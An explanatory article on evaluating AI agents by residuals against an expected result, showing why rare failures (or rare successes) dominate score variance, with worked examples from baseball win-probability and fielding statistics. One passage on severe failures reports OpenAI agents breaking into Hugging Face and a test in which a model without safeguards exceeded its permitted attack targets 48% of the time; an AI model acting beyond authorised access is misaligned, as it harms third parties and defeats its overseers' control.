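# Why scoring AI agents against an expected result makes rare failures dominate the evaluation

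## What it means to score an agent against an expectation

An AI agent is a software system, usually a large language model with tools attached, that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, and adjusting to the results. An evaluation measures how well it does this. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes the usual parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at the task is a trial, or run, and evaluators make several because an agent's behavior varies between runs. A grader (a piece of code, another model or a person) turns each run into a score. For an agent that books flights, the grader checks the database for a reservation rather than relying on what the agent tells the customer.

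The most common summary is the success rate, which is 90% for an agent that passes 90 tasks out of 100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that this average gives the same score to an agent that always fails the same few tasks and one that fails just as often at random. The paper also objects that the average counts a formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. The success rate also ignores how likely success was, so passing a task that every agent passes adds as much to the score as passing one that nearly every agent fails.

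To score an agent against an expectation, the evaluator first predicts the result that a stated reference, such as an average agent, would get. The evaluator then records how far the agent's actual result differs from that prediction.

### The residual

Major League Baseball introduced a score of this kind for outfielders in 2017, called Outs Above Average. For every fly ball, the league calculates a catch probability from the distance the fielder has to cover, the time he has and the direction he must run. This is the share of such balls that an average outfielder catches. The league's launch article, *Buxton tops in new Statcast metric Outs Above Average*, describes Byron Buxton's diving catch of a ball with a 24% catch probability. He gained 0.76 for the catch and would have lost 0.24 for a miss. On an easy ball that average outfielders catch 95% of the time, a fielder gains 0.05 for a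 catch and loses 0.95 for a miss.

In general, let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the probability of success that the expectation, or baseline, assigns to the task. The residual is

r = y − p

so a success scores 1 − p and a failure scores −p. If the agent's true chance of success is a, its average residual is a(1 − p) − (1 − a)p, which simplifies to a − p. An agent exactly as good as the baseline therefore averages zero, however hard or easy the tasks.

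Subtracting the expected result can reverse a ranking. When the launch article appeared, late in the 2017 season, Mike Trout had caught 88% of the balls hit his way and Robbie Grossman 75%. But Trout had the easiest chances of any regular outfielder, and an average fielder would have caught 90% of them. Grossman had the hardest, and an average fielder would have caught 75%. Trout was therefore two percentage points below average, while Grossman was average. The correction matters here because the two men faced different balls. If two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator subtracts the same p from both, so the gap between their raw success rates doesn't change. The evaluator can then use the residuals to see which events the gap comes from.

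Surgeons use the same kind of score. O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate*, describe a chart that tracks a surgeon's running total of expected deaths minus actual deaths. For an operation with an expected mortality of 5%, each survival moves the line up by 0.05 and each death moves it down by 0.95. It therefore takes nineteen survivals to offset one death, which matches the expected rate of one death in twenty operations.

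This arithmetic is why a few failures account for most of the difference between competent AI agents. Their routine successes add almost nothing to their scores, while each unexpected failure subtracts nearly a full point. For weak agents, the rare successes matter most instead. If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each task, a failure subtracts only 0.05 and a success adds 0.95.

### Whose expectation

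p depends on the reference. Suppose an agent has to buy 200 office chairs below a fixed price limit by bargaining over email with a supplier's agent, and the grader checks for a signed order under the limit. All figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Expected chance of success | Score for an order | Score for no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other agents | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Opponent's rating | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
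| Sample of human buyers | 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.85 |
| The agent's own past record | 0.98 | +0.02 | −0.98 |
| Perfect play | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

A success always scores one point more than a failure. The baseline only determines how that point is divided between credit for success and penalty for failure, and when the baseline is high, nearly all of it is penalty.

Outs Above Average bases its expectation on the average performer. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a pool of other agents. *DARE* (2026), a study of software repair, measures a task's difficulty by the share of agents that fail it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, 125 agent configurations attempted every task, and the order of difficulty was much the same for the stronger half of the agents as for the weaker half (a rank correlation of 0.894). The failure rate itself still depends on the pool, however, and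 adding stronger agents raises p for everyone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates each item's difficulty with an explicit statistical model of benchmark results.

Two more versions of the average-performer baseline, both from forecasting, appear in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The adjusted Brier score subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. The peer score used by Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares the logarithm of the forecaster's probability with the average of that logarithm over all the other forecasters.

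A human baseline compares an agent with people instead of with an expected result, and good baselines are scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the share of them that the system outperforms. Current practice falls short of this. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build agents, had two people attempt each task and let them use an AI coding assistant. *CogArena* (2026), which runs agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human figures from published studies. It reports an agent's result as a z-score, the number of human standard deviations above or below the human mean.

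People and agents also find different things hard. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, 44.4% of the tasks rated easy for humans, such as closing a pop-up window that moves, were hard for the agents, which averaged less than 30% of the available marks on them. An agent's failure on such a task is rare when measured against a human baseline but ordinary when measured against the average agent.

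Ratings such as chess's Elo turn the gap between two players' ratings into an expected result, p, which changes with each opponent. Comparing an agent with its own past results is mainly useful for catching regressions. Anthropic recommends keeping a regression suite, a set of tasks the agent already passes nearly 100% of the time, because a drop in the pass rate means something has broken. On such a suite, p is close to 1 by design.

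In the limiting case of this last baseline, p is the agent's true current chance of success on each task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits every score this way, into the model's own average on a question and a remainder. For a pass-or-fail question, the remainder is 1 − p if the model passes and −p if it fails. The remainder is pure luck and averages zero whatever the model's skill.

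### Good decisions that lose and bad ones that win

Perfect play is the strictest baseline. No agent has a better chance of success than a perfect one, so no agent can average above zero, and every departure from perfect play lowers the expected score. A single result can still score above zero by luck if even a perfect player sometimes fails. To remove this luck, the evaluator has to score the decision instead of the result.

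*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) scores agents against an expectation in 60 small puzzle worlds, each simple enough for a program to solve exactly. The agent may read some records and then travel back in time to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. In one world, a dance troupe needs its dragon head on the van. The agent can guarantee this by going back and carrying the head there itself. But if it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still in the hall, where it must then stay. Zhang scores each step by its regret, which is the best achievable chance of success before the step minus the best achievable chance after it. Looking at the photo lowers that chance from 100% to 30%, so its regret is 0.70.

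The agent receives the same penalty whatever the outcome. In three runs out of ten, the head was on the van all along, so the dance goes ahead and a grader that checks only the result gives full marks to a bad decision. Conversely, across the 30 worlds with a trap of this kind, the optimal policy has zero regret but still fails about one time in ten.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) point out that a poor decision in a card game "still wins its share of hands". They score three small language models at every decision in five games, partly against a computed near-optimal strategy. Poker and chess have older methods for the same purpose, including AIVAT, which reduces the effect of luck on poker results.

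People struggle to keep to the distinction even when they accept it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had the same information in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 participants and found the same effect, even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

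Outcomes are still evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that a judge who knows less than the decision maker may reasonably learn something from the result. Most evaluators of agents are in that position, because no exact solver exists for a task like buying chairs. They can only score many results so that luck averages out.

Variance and standard error describe how fast the average of a sample approaches the true average. Variance is the average squared distance of single results from their mean, which is p(1 − p) for a pass-or-fail task with success probability p. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a sample and the true average. For an observed success rate s over n independent tasks, Miller gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), so an agent that passes 90 tasks out of 100 has a standard error of three percentage points.

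### Whole tasks and single steps

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and the evaluator can score the whole task or each step. Step scores can be derived from predictions of the task's outcome. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) train a predictor to estimate, at every point in a run, the probability that the agent will eventually succeed. The basic credit for a step is the change in that probability from before the step to after it. After the last step, the actual result is used instead of a prediction, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Sports analysts call the same measure win probability added.

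In the chair example, the average agent is the baseline and the starting chance of success is 0.60. The agent makes a sensible opening offer, which raises the chance to 0.65. Then it lets slip that no other supplier has made a bid, and the chance falls to 0.25. The talks end without an order. The three credits are +0.05, −0.40 and −0.25, which add up to −0.60, the residual for the whole task. The credits always add up to the residual because the intermediate values cancel. If the supplier had given in anyway, the last credit would have been +0.75 and the total +0.40, but the slip would still have received −0.40. A blunder is a single decision, like this slip, that sharply lowers the expected result, whatever the actual result turns out to be.

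Step scores can therefore show where in a task a loss arose, which a task score can't do. Zhang found that for three of the five models, at least 97% of the regret in the trap worlds came from how the models read records, rather than from what they did afterwards.

A cruder method is to have people mark each step as right, neutral or wrong. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs in *AgentProcessBench*. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, 8.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong and 47.3% of the steps in failed runs were right. But the share of right steps can mislead. The model with the lowest success rate in the study had a fairly high share, because it gave up on hard tasks before it could make many mistakes. Crediting each step by how much it changes the probability of success avoids this problem, since giving up reduces that probability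 to zero.

That kind of credit requires a good predictor, and good predictors are hard to find early in a run. Liu and colleagues tested the standard kind, which estimates future reward, on two agent benchmarks. When they used it to pick the better of two possible actions, its accuracy fell towards chance as the decision moved further from the end of the task. Anthropic often advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that test designers did not foresee.

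## Why a few failures carry most of the information

Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks, each attempt either succeeds or fails, all failures are equally bad, and no result influences another. Suppose also that the baseline p is the agent's true chance of success on each task, so the agent performs exactly to expectation. None of these assumptions holds in real evaluations, but they make the argument easier to follow.

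The residual is then 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p. It averages zero, so its variance is the average of its square:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The first term comes from successes and the second from failures. The second term divided by the total is p, so failures contribute a fraction p of the variance and successes contribute 1 − p. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, 99% of the variance comes from the 1% of tasks it fails. Over 1,000 tasks with the expected number of failures, the sums are as follows.

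| | Number | Residual each | Sum of residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 990 | +0.01 | +9.9 | 0.099 |
| Failures | 10 | −0.99 | −9.9 | 9.801 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | | 0 | 9.9 |

The variance determines how far the agent's total moves from one batch of 1,000 tasks to the next. The typical movement is the square root of 9.9, or about 3.1 points, so the agent might fail seven times in one batch and thirteen in another.

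The distribution of the residuals is also very lopsided. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the long tail lies below the mean. For a single pass-or-fail result it equals (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is about −9.85 at p = 0.99. Averaging n results divides the skewness by √n, giving about −2.2 for 20 tasks and −0.3 for 1,000. In a test of 20 tasks, the agent has an 82% chance of making no mistakes, which gives an average residual of +0.01. One failure lowers the average to −0.04. Most tests of this length therefore slightly overstate the agent's reliability, while the rest understate it by at least four times as much.

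An evaluator can also measure how informative an event is by comparing likelihoods. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether an agent fails 1% of the time or 2%. A failure is twice as likely if the rate is 2%, so observing one doubles the odds that the rate is 2%. A success is only about 1% more likely if the rate is 1% (0.99 against 0.98), so it takes 69 successes to cancel the evidence of one failure.

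### Routine successes still add up

Failures dominate the variance of the score but not its mean. Each success in the table barely changes the score, but together the successes added 9.9 points, exactly as many as the failures subtracted. An agent that completes all 1,000 tasks without a failure finishes at +10, all from routine successes. In general, an agent with F failures finishes at 10 − F.

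A long run of successes is also strong evidence. If the evaluator is still choosing between failure rates of 1% and 2%, a thousand successes in a row shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 25,000.

The number of successes varies just as much as the number of failures, because the two always add up to 1,000, but the variation is easier to see in the smaller number. If one agent fails five tasks and another fails ten, the second has twice as many failures but only 0.5% fewer successes. An evaluator who wants to know why they differ can start with the fifteen failed runs and check how the other agent handled the same tasks. Tasks that both agents passed contribute nothing to the gap.

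A single failure can separate the top models on current leaderboards. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran 17 models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, with three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first place, each passing 58 of 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 passed 57.

Some evaluators remove routine successes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, includes the research-level physics questions of CritPt v2 in its overall index. Seven frontier models solved 30 of the 70 questions in all five attempts, so the company scores only the other 40. On those, GPT-6 Astra gets 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%. If both models passed all 30 omitted questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. The gap is 4.4 questions either way, but that is 11 percentage points on the shorter test and about 6 on the full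 set.

The shorter test takes fewer runs, but it can't detect a rare failure on the questions it leaves out. Seven models with five attempts each make 35 attempts per question. If the models fail a question 2% of the time, there is still a 49% chance that all 35 attempts succeed and the question is dropped from the test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from tasks that strong models nearly always pass. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. On single attempts, the top five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98%. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, which widened the spread from two percentage points to about twelve. Given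 several tries, all five got at least one answer right in every family, so they had the ability and differed in how often they failed.

These failure rates are higher than the same models would have on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts and a person would find the failure absurd.

The mistakes also had a common source, with visual perception involved in 73% of them. This breaks the assumption that results are independent. Suppose that the 1,000 tasks in the table fall into 100 groups of ten, and that the agent passes or fails each group as a whole. Failures still supply 99% of the variance, but the total typically varies by about 10 points instead of 3.1. Ten failures with one cause reveal only one weakness, so the score depends on even fewer separate events than the count of failures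 suggests.

### Competence causes the effect

Failures carry 99% of the variance even in the raw scores, before p is subtracted. The subtraction turns successes into small numbers and failures into large ones, but subtracting a constant from every result changes neither the variance nor the ranking. Raw scores of 990 ones and 10 zeros have a mean of 0.99, and their squared distances from that mean are exactly those in the table.

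A high baseline makes the penalty for each failure large, but failures dominate the variance only if the agent rarely fails. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks and is scored against a baseline of 0.99. It gains 0.01 for each success and loses 0.99 for each failure, so its average residual is −0.49. Although the penalty is 99 times the size of the gain, both results lie 0.5 from that average, and successes and failures each account for half the variance.

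Subtracting the expected result changes the variance when the expectation differs from task to task. An agent that succeeds on 99% of 900 easy tasks and 50% of 100 hard ones has an overall success rate of 94.1%, and its raw results have a variance of 0.0555 per task. About 39% of that variance comes from the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard tasks. Subtracting 0.99 from the easy results and 0.50 from the hard ones removes that part and leaves a variance of 0.0339.

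The residual measures how surprising a result is, given the task's difficulty. The raw score treats all failures alike, but the residual is −0.99 for each of the nine failures expected on easy tasks and −0.50 for each of the fifty expected on hard tasks. When the residuals are squared, one failure on an easy task weighs about four times as much as one on a hard task.

In the same example, the hard tasks are a tenth of the set but supply 74% of the remaining variance, because they produce many more unexpected results. Failures on easy tasks supply the other 26%. A few rare failures dominate a score only when nearly all the tasks are routine for the agent, since even a modest number of tasks that it is about equally likely to pass or fail can contribute more variance.

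### Where success is the rare event

When p = 0.50, every result moves the score by half a point, so neither successes nor failures dominate. When p is lower, successes carry more of the information, and for an agent that nearly always fails, they carry almost all of it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a current example. Bloom, who runs a website of questions posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and seemed among the most interesting and difficult. Five AI systems each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A successful attempt had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

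If Astra's own success rate is the expected result, each of its two successes adds 0.97 points and each of its 66 failures subtracts 0.03. The gains and losses again balance at about 1.9 points each, but successes now supply 97% of the variance. The five systems made 340 attempts in total, and their scores differ only because Astra succeeded on two of them.

Rare successes can also cluster. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single new insight could settle all seven, though that would surprise them.

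The balance depends on both the agent and the test, so the same agent can fail rarely on one test and often on another. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, another set of very hard mathematics problems. Artificial Analysis gives it 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The shares below treat every task within a test as equally hard.

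| Test taken by GPT-6 Astra | Success rate | Variance from successes | Variance from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | 2% | 98% |

When an agent fails most tasks, an evaluator can learn most about it from the few it solves. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, passes 13% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. For Astra, both the successes and the failures on that test are worth reading.

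If every agent passes a task, or every agent fails it, the scores have no variance and the task can't be used to tell the agents apart. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on its set of professional tasks, and that nearly every model scores exactly zero on the parts covering finance and law, so those parts can't distinguish most of the models from each other.

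Scores on a test can rise quickly from near zero to near the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents into unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves them to work out the goal. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness (the software that connects a model to its task) and 99.9% with one that preserved more of its reasoning between requests. These scores also reflect how efficiently the agent acts, so they aren't plain success rates. Still, an evaluator who once had to look for any sign of success on this test would now look for the remaining mistakes.

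### From tasks to steps

Even a very small failure rate per step becomes noticeable over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is 0.999^50, or about 95%. At 99% per step, it would be about 61%.

Fifty steps is an ordinary length for an agent's run. Chenchen Zhang's 2026 survey of methods for dividing credit among an agent's actions, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the usual range as 10 to more than 100 turns. One group's software-repair agents averaged about 64.

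In 1,000 runs of the 50-step task, the agent takes about 48,800 steps, since some runs end early. About 49 of those steps are mistakes, and they account for every failed task. At the first step, the agent's chance of finishing the task is 95.1%. A correct step raises that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point, while a mistake lowers it to zero. The asymmetry between successes and failures is therefore even greater for steps than for tasks.

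Real agents often recover from mistakes, as they did in some of the successful runs in Fan and colleagues' study, so the multiplication overstates the damage. A better estimate requires measuring how much each mistake affects the result.

Kakade and Langford proved what is now called the performance difference lemma in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The lemma compares two policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The difference between their expected results equals the expected sum, over the steps one policy takes, of how much each action raises or lowers the result expected under the other policy.

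The useful case here takes perfect play as the standard. A value function assigns each situation its expected final result. Let V*(s) be the chance of success from situation s if the agent plays perfectly from there on. Let Q*(s, a) be the chance of success if the agent first takes action a and then plays perfectly. The loss of a step is the regret from *Seen Is Set in Stone*:

ℓ = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

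A perfect action has a loss of exactly zero, and no action has a negative loss. If V(s₀) is the agent's own chance of success from the starting situation s₀, and the task has H steps, the lemma becomes

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_H]

where E means the average over the agent's runs. The left side is the agent's shortfall from perfect play, and the right side is its average total of step losses. Kakade and Langford stated the lemma for tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives the version for a fixed number of steps.

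The equation follows from how V* changes during a run. It starts at V*(s₀) and ends at 1 if the agent succeeds or 0 if it fails. At each step, the agent's choice lowers V* by ℓ, and then chance moves it up or down by an amount that averages zero. Over many runs the chance movements cancel, so the average final value is V*(s₀) minus the average total loss. That average is also the agent's chance of success, V(s₀), which gives the equation.

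Looking at the photo of the dragon head has a regret of 0.70. Suppose an agent does this in one run out of five and otherwise plays perfectly. The lemma gives a shortfall of 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, so the agent should succeed 86% of the time. Counting directly gives the same answer, because the agent always succeeds in four-fifths of the runs and succeeds 30% of the time in the rest.

By this measure, perfect steps don't change an agent's score, so its entire shortfall comes from the imperfect ones. But the lemma holds even when there are many imperfect steps. An agent that loses 0.01 at each of 50 steps falls short by 0.50, the same as one that makes 49 perfect moves and loses 0.50 on a single blunder. The losses are concentrated in a few steps only if the agent is competent enough to play perfectly most of the time.

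The choice of standard also affects where a loss appears. V* assumes perfect play for the rest of the task. If an agent enters a position that a perfect player could still rescue, that step scores zero, even if the agent doesn't know how to recover. The loss appears later, when the agent mishandles the position. If the standard were an average agent, the loss would appear earlier, but competent steps would no longer score exactly zero, since many would be better than average.

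Chenchen Zhang points out that when training methods use only the final result, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. One remedy is to restore the exact situation before a step, try both the agent's action and an alternative, and compare the results over many repetitions. A transcript may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt if it omits something that affected the outcome, such as the hidden state of a database.

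### When one failure is worse than many

So far, every failed task has lost the agent one point. Equal penalties are often wrong because failures differ in severity, as Rabanser and colleagues' examples of a formatting error and a deleted file show. In this invented example, a formatting error loses 1 point, a deleted file loses 100, and two agents have the following averages over 1,000 tasks.

| | Formatting errors | Deleted files | Success rate | Total cost |
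|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 10 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 101 |

Agent B fails a fifth as often as Agent A but does ten times as much damage. The deleted file accounts for 99% of B's damage and makes its variance per task about 1,000 times that of A. B has a 37% chance of getting through a batch of 1,000 tasks without deleting anything. An evaluator who saw such a batch would find about one formatting error and conclude that B was much better than A.

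The ranking depends on the weight given to the deletion. At a weight of 9 the two agents tie, and at any lower weight B is better. Counting every failure as one point doesn't avoid this choice, because that also gives the deletion a weight, in this case a very low one.

When some failures are much more severe than others, a rare failure can dominate the evaluation even if the agent fails often. Suppose an agent fails 500 of 1,000 tasks, losing one point for each of 499 mild failures and 100 points for deleting a file. The mild failures still account for most of the average loss. But variation depends on the squares of the losses, and the deletion's square is 10,000, against 499 for all the other failures together. About 95% of the variation therefore comes from one task in a thousand.

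Many graders can't score a destructive failure below a harmless one. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, is a set of programming tasks graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Artificial Analysis explains that an attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check. This stops an agent from earning partial credit for work with a serious defect. But zero is also the lowest possible score, so a destructive change gets the same score as a harmless one that doesn't work.

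An evaluator can instead measure severe failures on a test designed to provoke them. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol fails often enough in this test that ordinary success rates can tell the two models apart. Estimating the expected damage also requires knowing how often each model would meet such a situation in normal use, which the test doesn't measure.

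## What sports learned from win-probability scores

Baseball analysts have scored individual plays against an expected result since the late 1960s and have learned how much of such a score reflects skill. Their best-known measure is win probability added (WPA), which credits each play with the change in a team's chance of winning.

The calculation starts from a table that gives the chance of winning for each combination of inning, score, outs and occupied bases. Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* gives the example of a home team that trails by two runs in the third inning, with one out and runners on first and third. An average team wins from there 40% of the time against an average opponent. The batter then hits a triple that scores both runners and ties the game. This raises the chance of winning to 61%, so the batter gains 0.21 and the pitcher loses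 0.21. The fielders and runners get no share of the change, even if they deserved one.

In 1961, George Lindsey published a baseball team's chances of winning for different leads and innings. *Player Win Averages* (Mills and Mills, 1970) used such chances to score players. It drew on about 155,000 plays recorded from one season and on computer simulations of thousands of games from each of nearly 8,000 situations. In the deciding game of 1951, for example, the New York Giants were two runs behind in the last inning with one out and two men on base. The simulated team won from that position 26.4% of the time. Bobby Thomson won the real game with a home run, so he was credited with the remaining 73.6 percentage points. A ninth-inning home run by a team already six runs ahead is worth at most half a point.

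### The credits must add up

Like an agent's step credits, a team's credits over a game add up to its final result, vₙ (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), minus its starting chance of winning, v₀:

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁) = vₙ − v₀

Baseball win-probability tables start both teams at 50%. For each game, the winning players' scores therefore add up to +0.5 and the losing players' to −0.5, as Ben Clemens explains in FanGraphs' *I Think Win Probability Added Is a Neat Statistic*. A team that wins 100 games and loses 62 finishes the season at +19.

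If a team starts with a 95% chance of winning, its players' scores add up to 0.05 when it wins and −0.95 when it loses. One player's score can still exceed 0.05 in a win, but only if the team's chance of winning first fell and he then helped raise it again.

A relief pitcher who comes in to protect a lead at the end of a game can often lose far more win probability than he can gain. Dave Studeman lists the most critical relief appearances of the 2013 Baltimore Orioles in The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added*. Jim Johnson's appearance on May 26 scored −0.955, so Baltimore must have been at least 95.5% likely to win when he came in. He could have earned at most 0.045 by securing the win, and would need at least 22 such successes to make up for the one failure.

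Johnson had two more appearances below −0.8 that season, and the three totaled −2.58. The total for all of Baltimore's relief pitchers that year was +0.42. A year earlier it had been +13.9, the highest any team's relief pitchers had ever recorded.

### The same mistake at different times

WPA also depends on when a player succeeds or fails. Tom Tango, who supplied Baseball Reference's tables, measures this with the leverage index. His Hardball Times article *Crucial Situations* defines the index as the average size of the change in win probability from the next play, divided by the same average over all situations.

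In his example, the home team leads by three runs in the ninth inning, but the visitors have two men on base and nobody out. The home team's chance is 0.841. To keep the arithmetic simple, Tango lets the batter do one of two things. He hits a single 33% of the time, which lowers the chance by 0.140, or makes an out 67% of the time, which raises it by 0.069. The average change is

0.33 × 0.140 + 0.67 × 0.069 = 0.092

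The average over all situations is 0.0346, so the leverage index here is 2.7. Appelman reports in *Get to Know* that the index is below 1 in 60% of real situations and above 2 in only 10%.

Suppose the home team is one run behind with the bases loaded and two outs. According to River Ave. Blues, a baseball blog, the leverage index is 3.1 in the second inning and 10.9, the highest possible, in the ninth. Tango's *Crucial Situations, Part 2* in The Hardball Times shows that the win probability lost by making an out is roughly proportional to the index. A strikeout in the ninth therefore lowers a batter's score about three and a half times as much as the same strikeout in the second.

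The stakes can change just as much within one inning. In a 2003 playoff game, the Chicago Cubs led by three runs and had a 93.6% chance of winning when the eighth inning began. A double by the second batter, at a leverage of 0.59, lowered that chance by 3.2 percentage points. Four batters later, with the bases loaded and the lead down to two, another double lowered it by 36.3 points at a leverage of 5.18. Just before that, the shortstop had mishandled a ball. Tango attributed a loss of 18.4 points to him, the difference between the Cubs' chance after the error and their chance if he had made the play. By the end of the inning, their chance was 1.8%.

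### A routine task that players rarely fail

Major League Baseball's newest fielding score, which rates how well first basemen receive throws, does not include leverage, so it isolates the effect of rare failures. When an infielder picks up a ground ball, he usually throws it to the first baseman, who has to catch it and touch the base before the runner arrives. *Which 1B are best at receiving throws?* (2026) explains that the score works like the one for outfielders, except that the expected result depends on where the throw arrives and how close the runner is.

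Since 2021, 82% of throws to first basemen have been on target, and they have turned 98% of those into outs. A first baseman gains 0.01 of an out for making one of the easiest catches and loses 0.99 for missing it. He gains nearly 0.25 for converting a throw that other first basemen fail to convert about a quarter of the time.

Alec Burleson of St. Louis led the league in August 2026 with six more outs than average. Only two of the six came from on-target throws. He had converted 414 of 420, and an average first baseman would have converted about 412. His six failures dominate his score on these throws. Luck alone would typically move the count by about three in either direction, so his record on them is no evidence that he is better than average at them. The other four outs came from off-target throws, which were less than a fifth of his chances but did more to set him apart.

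It takes years for a gap to open between the best players. From 2021 to 2025, Matt Olson saved 28 more outs than an average first baseman and Freddie Freeman saved 23 more, according to the league's glossary entry, *First Base Receiving / Scoops*. The top two were therefore one out per season apart. By August 2026, Freeman was narrowly ahead in the count since 2021.

Receiving also adds few runs compared with hitting. Olson's 2021 season, the most valuable on record for receiving, was worth seven runs, while the best hitter of 2026 had added 48 by August.

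### Does WPA measure skill?

If WPA measured only skill, a player's score in one season would be a good guide to his score in the next. Appelman tested this in *Is WPA Predictive for Batters?*, using batters with more than 300 plate appearances (turns at bat), and compared WPA with measures that ignore the game situation. The figures below are r-squared values, the share of the variation among players' second-season results that their first-season results account for.

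| Measure | 2004 to 2005 | 2005 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Batting average | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| WPA | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| On-base percentage | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| On-base plus slugging (OPS) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Slugging percentage | 0.33 | 0.38 |

WPA repeats less well than on-base percentage (how often a batter reaches base) or slugging percentage (how many bases his hits are worth), but about twice as well as batting average. All three of these other measures ignore the game situation, so ignoring it does not by itself make a measure reliable.

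Teams want wins, and a measure can predict itself well without predicting them. Cybermetric (2026) therefore tested which 2001 statistic best predicted a batter's win value per plate appearance in 2002. OPS, which ignores the game situation, predicted it slightly better than 2001 win value did, with a correlation of 0.519. Even someone who cares only about next year's win value should therefore look at this year's context-neutral hitting.

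The part of WPA that repeats seems to come almost entirely from ordinary hitting. Cramer (1977), in *Do Clutch Hitters Exist?*, compared the Mills brothers' season score with a measure of how well each player hit regardless of the situation. Hitting quality explained about 80% of the differences between players' scores. Cramer attributed the rest to timing, and checked whether players with good timing in 1969 had it again in 1970. The r-squared between the two seasons was 0.038 in one league and 0.055 in the other, which he took as proof that timing was luck.

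A single play can account for much of how well timed a player's hitting appears over a season. Cramer calculated that one home run as decisive as Thomson's raises a regular player's season score by .040. The largest gap he found between a player's actual score and the score predicted from his hitting was .068.

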